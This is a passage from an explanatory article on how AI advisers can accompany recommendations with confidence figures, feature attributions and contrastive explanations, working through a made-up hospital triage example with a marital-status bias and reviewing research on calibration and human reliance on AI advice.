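# Confidence explanations, feature attributions and contrastive explanations for AI advice

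## Three kinds of explanation that can accompany AI advice

Confidence explanations, feature attributions and contrastive explanations are three kinds of information that an AI system can give with a recommendation. A confidence explanation states how likely the recommendation is to be correct, ideally with the grounds for that estimate. A feature attribution lists the facts of the case and how much each one counted for or against the recommendation. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the system recommends one option rather than a particular alternative. All three belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to their users. They matter most when a person makes the final decision, such as a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient or a bank employee deciding whether to approve a loan.

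### The adviser and the decision-maker

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) breaks AI-advised decision-making into two steps. First, an AI system (the adviser) makes a recommendation about a single case, with or without an explanation. Then a person (the decision-maker) makes the final decision, drawing on the facts of the case, the recommendation and any explanation. A departure is a decision, made or intended, that differs from the advice.

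The decision-maker also answers for the result. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) argue in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* that because an artificial agent has no legal position, a human must be accountable and therefore needs control over what happens. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it (European Commission, *Article 14*, version of 27 July 2026). They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the output automatically, a danger that the Act links especially to systems that make recommendations for human decisions.

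Being allowed to overrule an AI adviser helps people little if they cannot tell when to do so. Researchers describe this ability in terms of reliance.

### Appropriate reliance and overreliance

Relying on advice means acting on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is a state of mind. Trust guides the intention to rely, but people also follow a system to save time or reduce their workload. Decisions are usually classified by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it.

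| | Decision-maker follows the advice | Decision-maker departs from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described the two failures in 1997, for automation in general, as misuse (overreliance) and disuse (underreliance).

The table leaves out what the person would have done alone. A nurse who has already chosen the ward and then reads advice to choose it has followed the advice, but the advice made no difference. Max Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed in 2023 to record the person's decision before the advice arrives. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out their four outcomes. If the person starts out right and the advice is wrong, keeping the first decision is correct self-reliance and switching is overreliance. If the person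 starts out wrong and the advice is right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the first decision is incorrect self-reliance. Two rates summarise these outcomes: how often people keep a correct decision against wrong advice, and how often they give up a wrong decision for correct advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten measured reliance with the simple table, ten used the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, and two looked at whether the system's influence on the final decision did good or harm. Percentages of "overreliance" from different experiments may therefore not measure the same thing.

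Fok and Weld object more fundamentally to any scheme that grades reliance by outcome. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files and the adviser predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. By the table, a bank employee who followed the advice both times relied appropriately once and overrelied once, though nothing in the files distinguished the two cases. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy, so that reliance is appropriate if the person follows the adviser whenever the adviser is expected to do better than the person would. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe the ideal similarly, as using the AI on the problems where it is more accurate and one's own judgment on the rest.

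The strategy standard is more sensible for someone facing a single case, since nobody can act on an outcome that has not happened yet. Triage is harder still, because if a patient recovers on the ward, no one finds out how the same patient would have fared in intensive care. The outcome standard works in experiments because the researchers know, or stipulate, the right answer, and most of the evidence on explanations uses it. Under this standard, "appropriate reliance" means following advice when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong, and "overreliance" means following advice that is wrong.

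Good reliance in this sense does not guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people who classify images into 1,000 categories, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 50%. Their AI adviser is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both people see exactly when it is right. They follow it in those cases and otherwise work alone, so the first reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% accuracy and the second 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Both have near-perfect reliance, but the second still gets 45% of the images wrong. The same problem can arise in triage when a patient can be sent home, to the ward or to intensive care. If the adviser wrongly recommends intensive care for a patient who needs the ward, a nurse who sends that patient home has rejected wrong advice but still made a bad decision.

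### What each kind of explanation is for

The grouping into confidence, attribution and contrast comes from van der Waa and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, though each kind is older than their paper. They designed three ways for a human and an AI system to share morally charged work, in which the system only advises, divides the decisions between itself and the human, or decides alone under supervision. They saw a use for all three kinds of explanation in the advising design, which they called data-driven decision support, and gave each a separate purpose.

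A confidence explanation is meant to help the decision-maker judge whether to trust the advice. It should make them less likely to follow weak advice and less likely to ignore strong advice.

A feature attribution helps the decision-maker find bias or faulty reasoning behind the advice. Van der Waa and colleagues give the example of a system that favours certain patients because of their marital status, although ethical guidelines prohibit this.

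When the decision-maker is about to depart from the advice, a contrastive explanation compares the intended decision with the advised one and may point out information the person overlooked. It therefore mainly helps catch the decision-maker's mistakes, whereas feature attribution mainly helps catch the adviser's. The advised option is called the fact, and the option it is compared with, here the person's intended decision, is called the foil.

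These are intentions, but participants hardly used the explanations under time pressure in a triage experiment that van der Waa and colleagues ran with seven health professionals. The design also requires sufficiently accurate advice and faithful explanations. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the advice. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that if both conditions fail, people can drift towards wrong decisions without noticing.

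Fok and Weld argue that an explanation need not be faithful to help with a single decision. In their view, it helps only as far as it lets the person check that the advice is correct, and an unfaithful explanation can do that too. A path drawn through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, however the system found it. The argument is convincing for mazes but does not carry over to the search for bias, where the decision-maker wants to know what produced the advice. An attribution that hides the role of marital status fails completely at that task. Fok and Weld exclude audits of AI systems from their argument.

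### Protected attributes

In van der Waa and colleagues' example, marital status is a protected attribute, meaning a personal characteristic that law or ethical guidelines bar from influencing the decision. Which characteristics are protected depends on the place and the kind of decision. California law protects marital status in medical care. The state's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers it, and hospitals and doctors' offices must comply with the act, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Discrimination at Business Establishments*.

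In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination in services, including National Health Service treatment. But according to *Part 3* of the Act's official explanatory notes, those rules do not apply to discrimination against people because they are married or in a civil partnership. The same line in a feature attribution could point to unlawful treatment in a Californian hospital but fall outside the equivalent British rules.

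Ethical guidelines can prohibit using an attribute even when no statute does. In April 2020 the Massachusetts public health department issued standards for care in a crisis, when hospitals might not have enough resources for everyone (DPH, 2020). The standards required decisions to be based on biological factors related to how likely a patient was to benefit and by how much. They declared race, disability, gender and perceived social worth irrelevant, among other factors. The list doesn't mention marital status, but it is explicitly incomplete, and the principle would exclude marital status too unless it changed the treatment's effect on the patient.

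### Explanations by example and descriptions of a whole model

Explanations by example, which show the decision-maker other cases, are easy to confuse with the three kinds here. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) distinguishes between examples that are similar to the present case and received the same output, and examples that differ slightly from it and received a different output. A nurse might see five earlier patients with similar symptoms whom the adviser also assigned to intensive care. She would have to work out what they had in common, whereas a feature attribution would list the facts and how much each contributed to the advice.

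Confidence explanations, feature attributions and contrastive explanations, as van der Waa and colleagues use them in decision support, all concern the advice in a single case. A description of a whole model covers how the system treats cases in general. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, write that when a system is too complex to read directly, developers often train a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate it, and show people the simple model. They point out that a doctor would want such an overview when starting to work with a risk-assessment tool, but would want the reasoning about a particular patient when treating them.

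The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that a full confidence explanation should refer to the adviser's past decisions in similar situations, which means using examples as evidence. Some researchers would not count a statement of confidence as an explanation. Liao and Varshney distinguish a narrow sense of explainable AI, limited to a model's internal processes, from a broad one that includes its performance and uncertainty, and confidence fits only the broad sense.

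The three kinds are easier to tell apart by the question each one answers. Liao and colleagues took this approach when they interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, using a bank of questions that people might ask about an AI system. They matched feature attributions to "why" questions and contrastive methods to "why not" questions, among others. They drew on Brian Lim and Anind Dey's earlier list of what people want to know about software that adapts to its surroundings, which already included certainty, why and why not.

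### A triage example

The example below shows how the three kinds of explanation differ. Its patients, scores and percentages are made up, but the setting comes from a task by van der Waa and colleagues. In that task, participants sent patients home, to a general ward or to intensive care during a pandemic, and could see each patient's marital status on the screen.

The adviser scores each of the three options and recommends the one with the highest score. Every option has a starting value, and each fact that is true of the patient adds or subtracts a fixed number of points.

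| Option | Starting value | Severe symptoms | Low oxygen | Married |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | −1.2 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Ward | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Home | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The scores only rank the options and are not probabilities. Of the hospital's patients, 40% have severe symptoms, 30% have low oxygen and 50% are married. These percentages don't affect the advice, but some explanation methods need them to compare a patient with the average patient.

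The table describes the whole model, and anyone who reads it can see that being married adds as many points to the intensive care score as low oxygen does. The hospital's guidelines prohibit any use of marital status, so it is a protected attribute here. The nurse who makes the decisions has never seen the table.

Two patients arrive with severe symptoms. Patient A has normal oxygen and is married. Patient B has low oxygen and is unmarried.

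| Option | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | −1.2 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 1.8 | −1.2 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 1.8 |
| Ward | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| Home | −1.0 | −1.0 − 1.0 = −2.0 |

The adviser gives both patients a score of 1.8 and recommends intensive care. The last point of that score comes from marriage for patient A and from low oxygen for patient B. The nurse sees only the recommendation and intends to send both patients to the ward. Before she goes against the advice, she could ask how likely it is to be correct for each patient, which facts about the patient led to it, and why the adviser recommends intensive care rather than the ward.

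## What a confidence explanation says and where the number comes from

The nurse first asked how likely the advice is to be correct. To answer this, developers usually turn the adviser's scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the shares add up to 100%. The recommended option's share is the adviser's confidence.

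| Option | A: score | A: e to that power | A: probability | B: score | B: e to that power | B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 1.8 | 6.05 | 66% | 1.8 | 6.05 | 59% |
| Ward | 1.0 | 2.72 | 30% | 1.4 | 4.06 | 40% |
| Home | −1.0 | 0.37 | 4% | −2.0 | 0.14 | 1% |

The adviser is 66% confident for patient A and 59% confident for patient B, although intensive care scores 1.8 for both. The confidence differs because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Patient B's low oxygen adds 1.0 to the intensive care score but also 0.4 to the ward score, so intensive care leads by only 0.4. Patient A's marriage adds nothing to the ward score, so intensive care leads by 0.8. The adviser is therefore more confident about the patient whose marital status decided the advice.

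Nothing in the formula ensures that 66% of such recommendations are right. If a programmer doubled every number in the adviser's scoring table, the adviser would recommend the same options, but its confidence would rise to 83% for patient A and 69% for patient B. Only a comparison with actual results can show which figures to believe.

### Calibration

An adviser is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its advice that proves correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, require this at every level of confidence, so 80% of the advice given with 80% confidence should be right, and 60% of the advice given with 60% confidence. A single case can't confirm or refute such a figure, so the 66% may still be sound even if patient A turns out not to need intensive care.

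The most common summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the advice into bins by stated confidence and measure the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving bins with more cases more weight:

ECE = sum over all bins of (cases in the bin ÷ all cases) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose the adviser has given 100 pieces of advice at 90% confidence, of which 75 were right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 were right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075. The average does not show that all of the error is in the 90% group, where the advice looks safest. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues therefore also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap, here 0.15.

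The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, as *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out. If 75 of the 100 recommendations at 60% had been right, the same number as at 90%, each group would be off by 0.15 and the ECE would be 0.15. But if a researcher put all 200 cases into one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75% and the ECE would be zero.

### Discrimination

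An adviser that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But the nurse sees the same number for every patient, so can't use it to tell which advice is wrong. That requires discrimination, the adviser's ability to give higher confidence to its right advice than to its wrong advice.

An adviser can also have good discrimination and poor calibration. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, simulated an AI system that was right half the time and shifted its stated confidence upwards for one group of participants. An ideal observer who knew that the line between right and wrong answers lay at about 75% confidence instead of 50% could still have told them apart with 97% accuracy. People can learn such corrections, but they need feedback on many cases.

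In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of them, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. More often than not, though, it had given higher probabilities to the problems it resolved than to those it didn't. The calibration result probably somewhat overstates the model's overconfidence, because a model that picks problems by its own estimates will tend to pick the ones it has overestimated. The gap might be smaller on problems chosen by someone else.

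Many recent studies use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The Brier score doesn't require bins, but it mixes calibration with discrimination. The adviser that always states 70% gets 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, even though it is perfectly calibrated. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and states 25% gets a better score, 0.1875.

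### Recalibration

Guo and colleagues drew attention to calibration in 2017 by showing that the accurate neural networks of the time were badly overconfident. A 110-layer image classifier had an ECE of 16.5% on a standard set of pictures in 100 categories. They traced part of the problem to training. A network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, and large networks have the capacity to keep doing so. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that other researchers have since corroborated some of these findings.

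Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by a single number, the temperature T, before applying softmax, and leaves the trained network unchanged. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit the known answers in a separate set of cases. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. For the 110-layer classifier, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

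With T = 2, the triage adviser's confidence would fall to 52% for patient A and 51% for patient B. It would still recommend intensive care for both, because dividing all the scores by the same number never changes which one is highest. Temperature scaling therefore can't make an adviser more accurate. At T = 5, the adviser's confidence would be 41% for patient A and 42% for patient B, so scaling can change which patient it is more confident about.

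Other methods sometimes recalibrate a trained model better than temperature scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls the simplest and most effective. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) compared temperature scaling with three other methods on networks that predicted rain and loan repayment. They preferred isotonic regression for both. Isotonic regression replaces each stated confidence with a value fitted to the observed results, while ensuring that a higher original confidence never ends up below a lower one. It reduced the loan model's ECE from 0.064 to 0.006, while accuracy stayed at about 81%.

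All these methods depend on future cases resembling the ones used for the adjustment. If a hospital chose its model's temperature before a pandemic, it would have little reason to trust the resulting percentages during the pandemic.

### Explaining the number

The nurse cannot tell from the 66% alone what it is based on, even if it is well calibrated. Abeyrathna and Hafver, researchers at the Norwegian company DNV, argue that a measure of uncertainty has limited value unless people understand its basis. Two methods are meant to explain that basis, one using past cases and the other using hypothetical changes to the present case.

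In *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020) calculate confidence from past cases, without using the adviser's internal workings. Their system stores earlier cases with the correct decision for each. When new advice arrives, it finds the most similar cases and sorts them by whether the same advice would have been right or wrong. Suppose the advice for patient A is intensive care, which would have been right for 14 of the 20 most similar patients and wrong for six. The simplest version of the formula gives (14 − 6) ÷ 20 = 0.4, on a scale from −1 (certainly wrong) to +1 (certainly right). More refined versions give more weight to closer matches.

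People can easily misread the 0.4 as a 40% chance that the advice is right, when it would have been right in 70% of the similar cases. The counts are clearer, and the explanation that van der Waa and colleagues propose includes them. In their 2021 triage paper, they suggest giving only the count when time is short, because reviewing the cases takes time and effort.

The nurse can inspect such evidence and object, for example, that the 20 patients were much older than patient A. But 20 cases give only a rough estimate, since 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from just under 50% to about 85%. Adding cases narrows this range but brings in less similar patients, and eventually the figure just reflects how common each decision is in the whole memory.

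On heart disease diagnoses and handwritten digits, the case-based measure did about as well as the confidence scores of three kinds of model. The test checked only whether the measure was positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, so it doesn't show that the measure is calibrated. Van der Waa and colleagues also interviewed ship's operators, who understood the case-based measure better than softmax but preferred softmax. The operators expected that estimating confidence in their work would have to be complicated.

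The other method answers a question such as "why 66% and not 50%?" In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) search for the smallest change to a case that would move the confidence past a chosen threshold without changing the prediction. In one example, a model predicts that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000 a year, with a confidence score of 57.8%. The explanation is that the score would have been 30.1% if the person had been a manager. The score is the difference between the probabilities of the two possible answers, so 57.8% corresponds to a probability of about 79% that the person earns less than $50,000. Other systems can define confidence differently, so a good explanation has to include the definition used.

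Le and colleagues tested the method with 180 people in two studies. Participants had to pick which of three people the model would be most confident about. Those who saw counterfactual explanations, as tables or as graphs, did better than those who saw none, so the explanations helped people predict the model's confidence. The studies did not test whether the explanations helped anyone decide when to follow the model. Participants who saw explanations also reported more trust in the model, which is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it.

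Because the prediction must stay the same, the nurse in the triage example could discover the marital-status bias from patient B, whose recommendation it didn't affect, but not from patient A, whose recommendation depended on it. For patient B, the only change to a single fact that would leave the recommendation at intensive care is being married, which would raise confidence from 59% to 80%. For patient A, the only such change is low oxygen, which would also raise confidence to 80%. Making patient A unmarried would switch the advice to the ward, so the method rules it out.

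### Confidence from language models

Many advisers are now language models, which can advise on almost any subject but have no fixed list of options to score. There are three common ways to get a confidence figure from them.

The first uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A developer can ask the model whether its own answer is true and take the probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence. *Certainty robustness* (2026) cautions that token probabilities reflect what sounds plausible given the training data, not verified fact. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that outsiders often can't get these probabilities for commercial models.

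The second way is to ask the model for a percentage. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested this with 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some nobody could answer without special access to the facts. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. Nearly all the percentages it gave were either near 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and the wording of well-known texts. Newer models have since replaced the best ones in the test.

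Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 an honest random guesser would get. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but the always-70% adviser would also score worse than 0.1875. They also found that larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but this too is weak evidence about calibration, since higher accuracy also improves the Brier score. The finding still suggests that the 2017 pattern of bigger networks being more overconfident does not simply carry over to language models.

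Other work is less encouraging about stated percentages. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models (three to nine billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities was a much better guide to which answers were correct. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models' self-descriptions match their behaviour, notes that reinforcement learning, a standard stage of training, can worsen calibration.

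The third way is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the most common answer appears. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared this with the other two on 50 graduate-level science questions, using the older and smaller model gpt-4.1-mini. Agreement had the strongest correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for token probabilities. Stated confidence was better for choosing which questions to leave unanswered. With so few questions, none of these differences was reliable, and no method worked well enough on its own. A model can also make the same mistake every time. The triage adviser follows fixed rules, so its agreement about patient A would be 100% even if its answer were wrong.

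A language model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, measures how often models guess instead. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm revised the questions in October, so later results are not strictly comparable with these. On the new version, two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%.

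The hallucination rate differs from the chance that a given answer is wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has the highest net score, 67, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These figures imply that about 12% of its answers are wrong and the remaining 9% of questions are unanswered or only partly answered. Its hallucination rate is then about 57%, yet about 87% of the full answers it gives are right. A decision-maker who has received an answer needs the 87% figure. A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining most of what it doesn't know, even if it knows very little. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

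The net scores have improved quickly. When the test first came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models were right only slightly more often than wrong.

### When "correct" means matching biased decisions

Calibration compares confidence with a record of correct answers, so someone has to decide what counts as correct. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) described advisers that learn from other people's past decisions. The one in their experiment learned from ten non-experts who each assigned care to 16 patients, and it recommended the option they had chosen most often. Advice from such an adviser counts as correct if it matches what people would have decided.

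Suppose that the hospital's former staff favoured married patients, and that their decisions about patients with severe symptoms match the adviser's probabilities:

| Patients with severe symptoms | Sent to intensive care by former staff | Adviser's probability for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Married, normal oxygen (like patient A) | 66 of 100 | 66% |
| Unmarried, normal oxygen | 42 of 100 | 42% |
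| Unmarried, low oxygen (like patient B) | 59 of 100 | 59% |

The adviser is perfectly calibrated against this record. But it is also biased, because marriage alone raises a patient's chance of intensive care from 42% to 66%. Checking married and unmarried patients separately would not reveal a problem, since the figures are accurate for both groups. Temperature scaling would not help either, because developers would fit the temperature to the same decisions.

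Suppose that only 42 of every 100 patients with severe symptoms and normal oxygen, whether or not they were married, really needed intensive care. The adviser's 66% for patient A would then be 24 percentage points too high as an estimate of medical need, but still exactly right as a prediction of what the former staff would have done. A confidence explanation should include what the percentage predicts, because "66% likely to match past decisions" is a much weaker reason to follow the advice than "66% likely to be what this patient needs".

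Evidence from similar past cases would come from the same record. If the system counted marital status when looking for similar patients, it would compare patient A mainly with married patients, and the evidence would support the 66% figure. If it ignored marital status, and half of the similar patients were married, the figure would drop to 54%. Married and unmarried patients would then be treated alike, but the figure would still be too high because the average would include the favoured decisions.

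Li and Steyvers, citing 2016 work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, note that developers who insist on good calibration may also have to give up some fairness. In the triage example, the more basic problem is the record itself. To find the error in patient A's 66%, the hospital would need a standard of correctness other than that record, such as the judgment of doctors who reviewed the patients' files with marital status removed.

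## How people use an adviser's stated confidence

Stated confidence is supposed to improve decisions because people can follow the advice when the number is high and use their own judgment when it is low. This works only if four conditions hold:

- The number tracks how often the advice is correct.
- The decision-maker reads the number correctly.
- The decision-maker knows how likely they are to be right without the advice.
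- The adviser and the decision-maker make mistakes on different cases.

Good calibration helps only with the first of these, so a perfectly calibrated adviser may still not lead to better decisions.

### When following the advice pays

Suppose the hospital has corrected the adviser's record, so it now shows that 66% of patients like A and 59% of patients like B need intensive care. The nurse judges each patient individually and notices things the adviser has no data on, such as how a patient looks. Working alone, she correctly judges 70% of patients like A and 50% of patients like B.

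| Of 100 patients | Like patient A | Like patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 46 | 30 |
| Only the adviser right | 20 | 29 |
| Only the nurse right | 24 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 21 |

Following the advice changes the result only when either the nurse or the adviser is right and the other is wrong. For patients like A, the nurse is right in 24 of those cases and the adviser in 20, so she should keep her own decision even though the adviser is 66% confident. For patients like B, she should follow the advice, although the adviser is only 59% confident. In general, following advice improves a person's decisions only where the adviser is more likely than the person to be right, and the person can't tell this from the adviser's confidence alone.

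The table also shows why it matters whether the nurse and the adviser make different mistakes. If the nurse always knew when to follow the adviser, she would be right about 90 of the 100 patients like A. But if the 70 patients she gets right on her own included all 66 that the adviser gets right, even perfect use of the advice would leave her at 70.

### Better-calibrated trust without better decisions

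In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts from the 1994 US census. After 20 practice cases, each participant did 40 more. For each of these, they made a prediction, received information from the adviser, and then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's. They earned five cents for each correct submission and lost two for each wrong one.

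Half the participants saw the adviser's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers also varied whether participants saw the adviser's prediction before choosing, and whether the adviser had data on marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. This made eight groups of nine people. The adviser was right in 75% of cases, and participants on their own were right in 65%.

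Seeing the adviser's confidence helped people calibrate their trust, meaning that they relied on the adviser more when it was more likely to be right. People who saw the number chose the adviser's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it chose the prediction about equally often at every confidence level. But final decisions were no more accurate with the number than without it.

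Zhang and colleagues think this happened because the cases that were hard for the adviser were also hard for people. When the adviser's confidence was low, participants' own judgment was no better, and when its confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already. Telling participants a person's marital status, which the adviser didn't have, made no significant difference either. But this was a weak test of extra knowledge, because lacking marital status lowered the adviser's accuracy on ordinary cases by only about one percentage point.

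In a second experiment, nine people saw a feature attribution instead of a confidence figure. The researchers expected an attribution in which no fact stood out to warn people that the advice was weak. But showing attributions had no noticeable effect on trust calibration, as participants chose the adviser's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

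*Why not both?* (2025) describes a similar income task, with cases selected so that people and the adviser were each sometimes sure and sometimes unsure. Accuracy rose mainly when the person was unsure and the adviser was sure. People who saw only the adviser's prediction also improved on those cases, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that showing confidence helps. They may have taken advice because they had no firm view of their own. Participants' own confidence affected their self-reported reliance on the adviser about three times as much as the adviser's confidence did.

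People and AI can do much better together when their mistakes differ. For *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues organised trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. The question writers deliberately mixed things that are hard for people with things that are hard for AI. On the questions that teams discussed, the players' first answers were right 43% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers 59%, and the teams' final answers 82%.

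Stated confidence contributed little to that gain. Teams mostly followed answers on which their AI teammates agreed, or relied on their own knowledge. They cited confidence in only 2.2% of decisions, and it led them to the right answer barely more often than chance. This poor result rests on at most a few dozen decisions, but it plausibly arose because different people had built the AI systems, so 90% confidence from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

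### Reading the number

Most people do not notice when an adviser's confidence is wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues had 126 people identify cities from photographs with the help of an adviser. The adviser was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 29% of those with the underconfident adviser and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem.

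The well-calibrated adviser raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident adviser and 6.5 for the underconfident one. Participants followed too much of the overconfident adviser's wrong advice and rejected too much of the underconfident adviser's correct advice.

The researchers then told another 126 people whether the adviser was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated adviser now recognised the problem. But they also trusted the advice less, although it was as accurate as before, and relied on it too little. Their results did not significantly improve. People who are warned that 80% is too high still don't know what the number should be, and many seem to have concluded that the adviser was bad at recognising cities.

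Li and Steyvers instead let 200 participants learn from experience, over 50 rounds of watching moving coloured dots. In each round, an adviser said which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, and participants judged whether the adviser was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the stated confidence could help participants judge. Each participant had one of four advisers.

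| Adviser's confidence | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high confidence signals error) | 42% | 69% |

In the reversed group, 44% of participants failed to learn, meaning they were right in at most 60% of the last 20 rounds. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% failed to learn.

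Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model based on log-odds. Odds compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong, so 80% confidence means odds of 4 to 1. If c is the adviser's stated confidence and v is how likely the participant thinks the advice is to be correct, then:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The number b is the participant's baseline trust, and w is how strongly they respond to the stated confidence. Someone who takes the stated confidence at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. If w is zero, they ignore the stated confidence, and if w is negative, they treat high confidence as a bad sign.

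Participants started with a b of about 0.60 and a w of about 0.69, so they treated advice given with 50% confidence as 65% likely to be right. After 50 rounds with the overconfident adviser, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. Participants would therefore treat advice given with 60% confidence as 71% likely to be right at the start, but only 32% likely by the end.

After each round, the model compares v with the result, which counts as 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. It then moves b by a fraction of the difference, and w by a fraction of the difference multiplied by the log-odds of the stated confidence. A mistake made with 90% confidence therefore changes w much more than one made with 55%. In the reversed group, the learners' w fell to −2.15, while the non-learners' ended near zero. The non-learners had largely stopped using the stated confidence but had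 not learned to reverse it.

Participants had unusually good conditions for learning. They found out immediately after every round whether the adviser had been right, whereas a triage nurse may find out weeks later or never. The adviser's confidence also separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. Because participants could not usefully count the dots themselves, the experiment did not test whether they could weigh the adviser's judgment against their own.

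Making confidence figures more accurate does not necessarily change how people use them. In their rain and loan experiments, Nizri and colleagues showed some people the original figures and others calibrated ones. For rain, 150 people said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and for loans, 175 people said how likely they would be to approve an application. Calibration did not change people's stated trust or how closely their decisions followed the predictions. There may have been too little to correct, since even the rain figures, the worse of the two sets, were originally off by only about nine percentage points.

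Nizri and colleagues also tried to correct for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the formula and settings the researchers used, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%, so a system would have to display about 90% to convey a 79% chance.

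Decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers applied this correction to the calibrated figures. That doesn't make the decisions better, and the displayed figures are no longer calibrated. A nurse who kept a record would find that advice marked 90% was right only 79% of the time. If she learned to discount it, as Li and Steyvers' participants did, the correction would stop working.

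### Knowing one's own chance of being right

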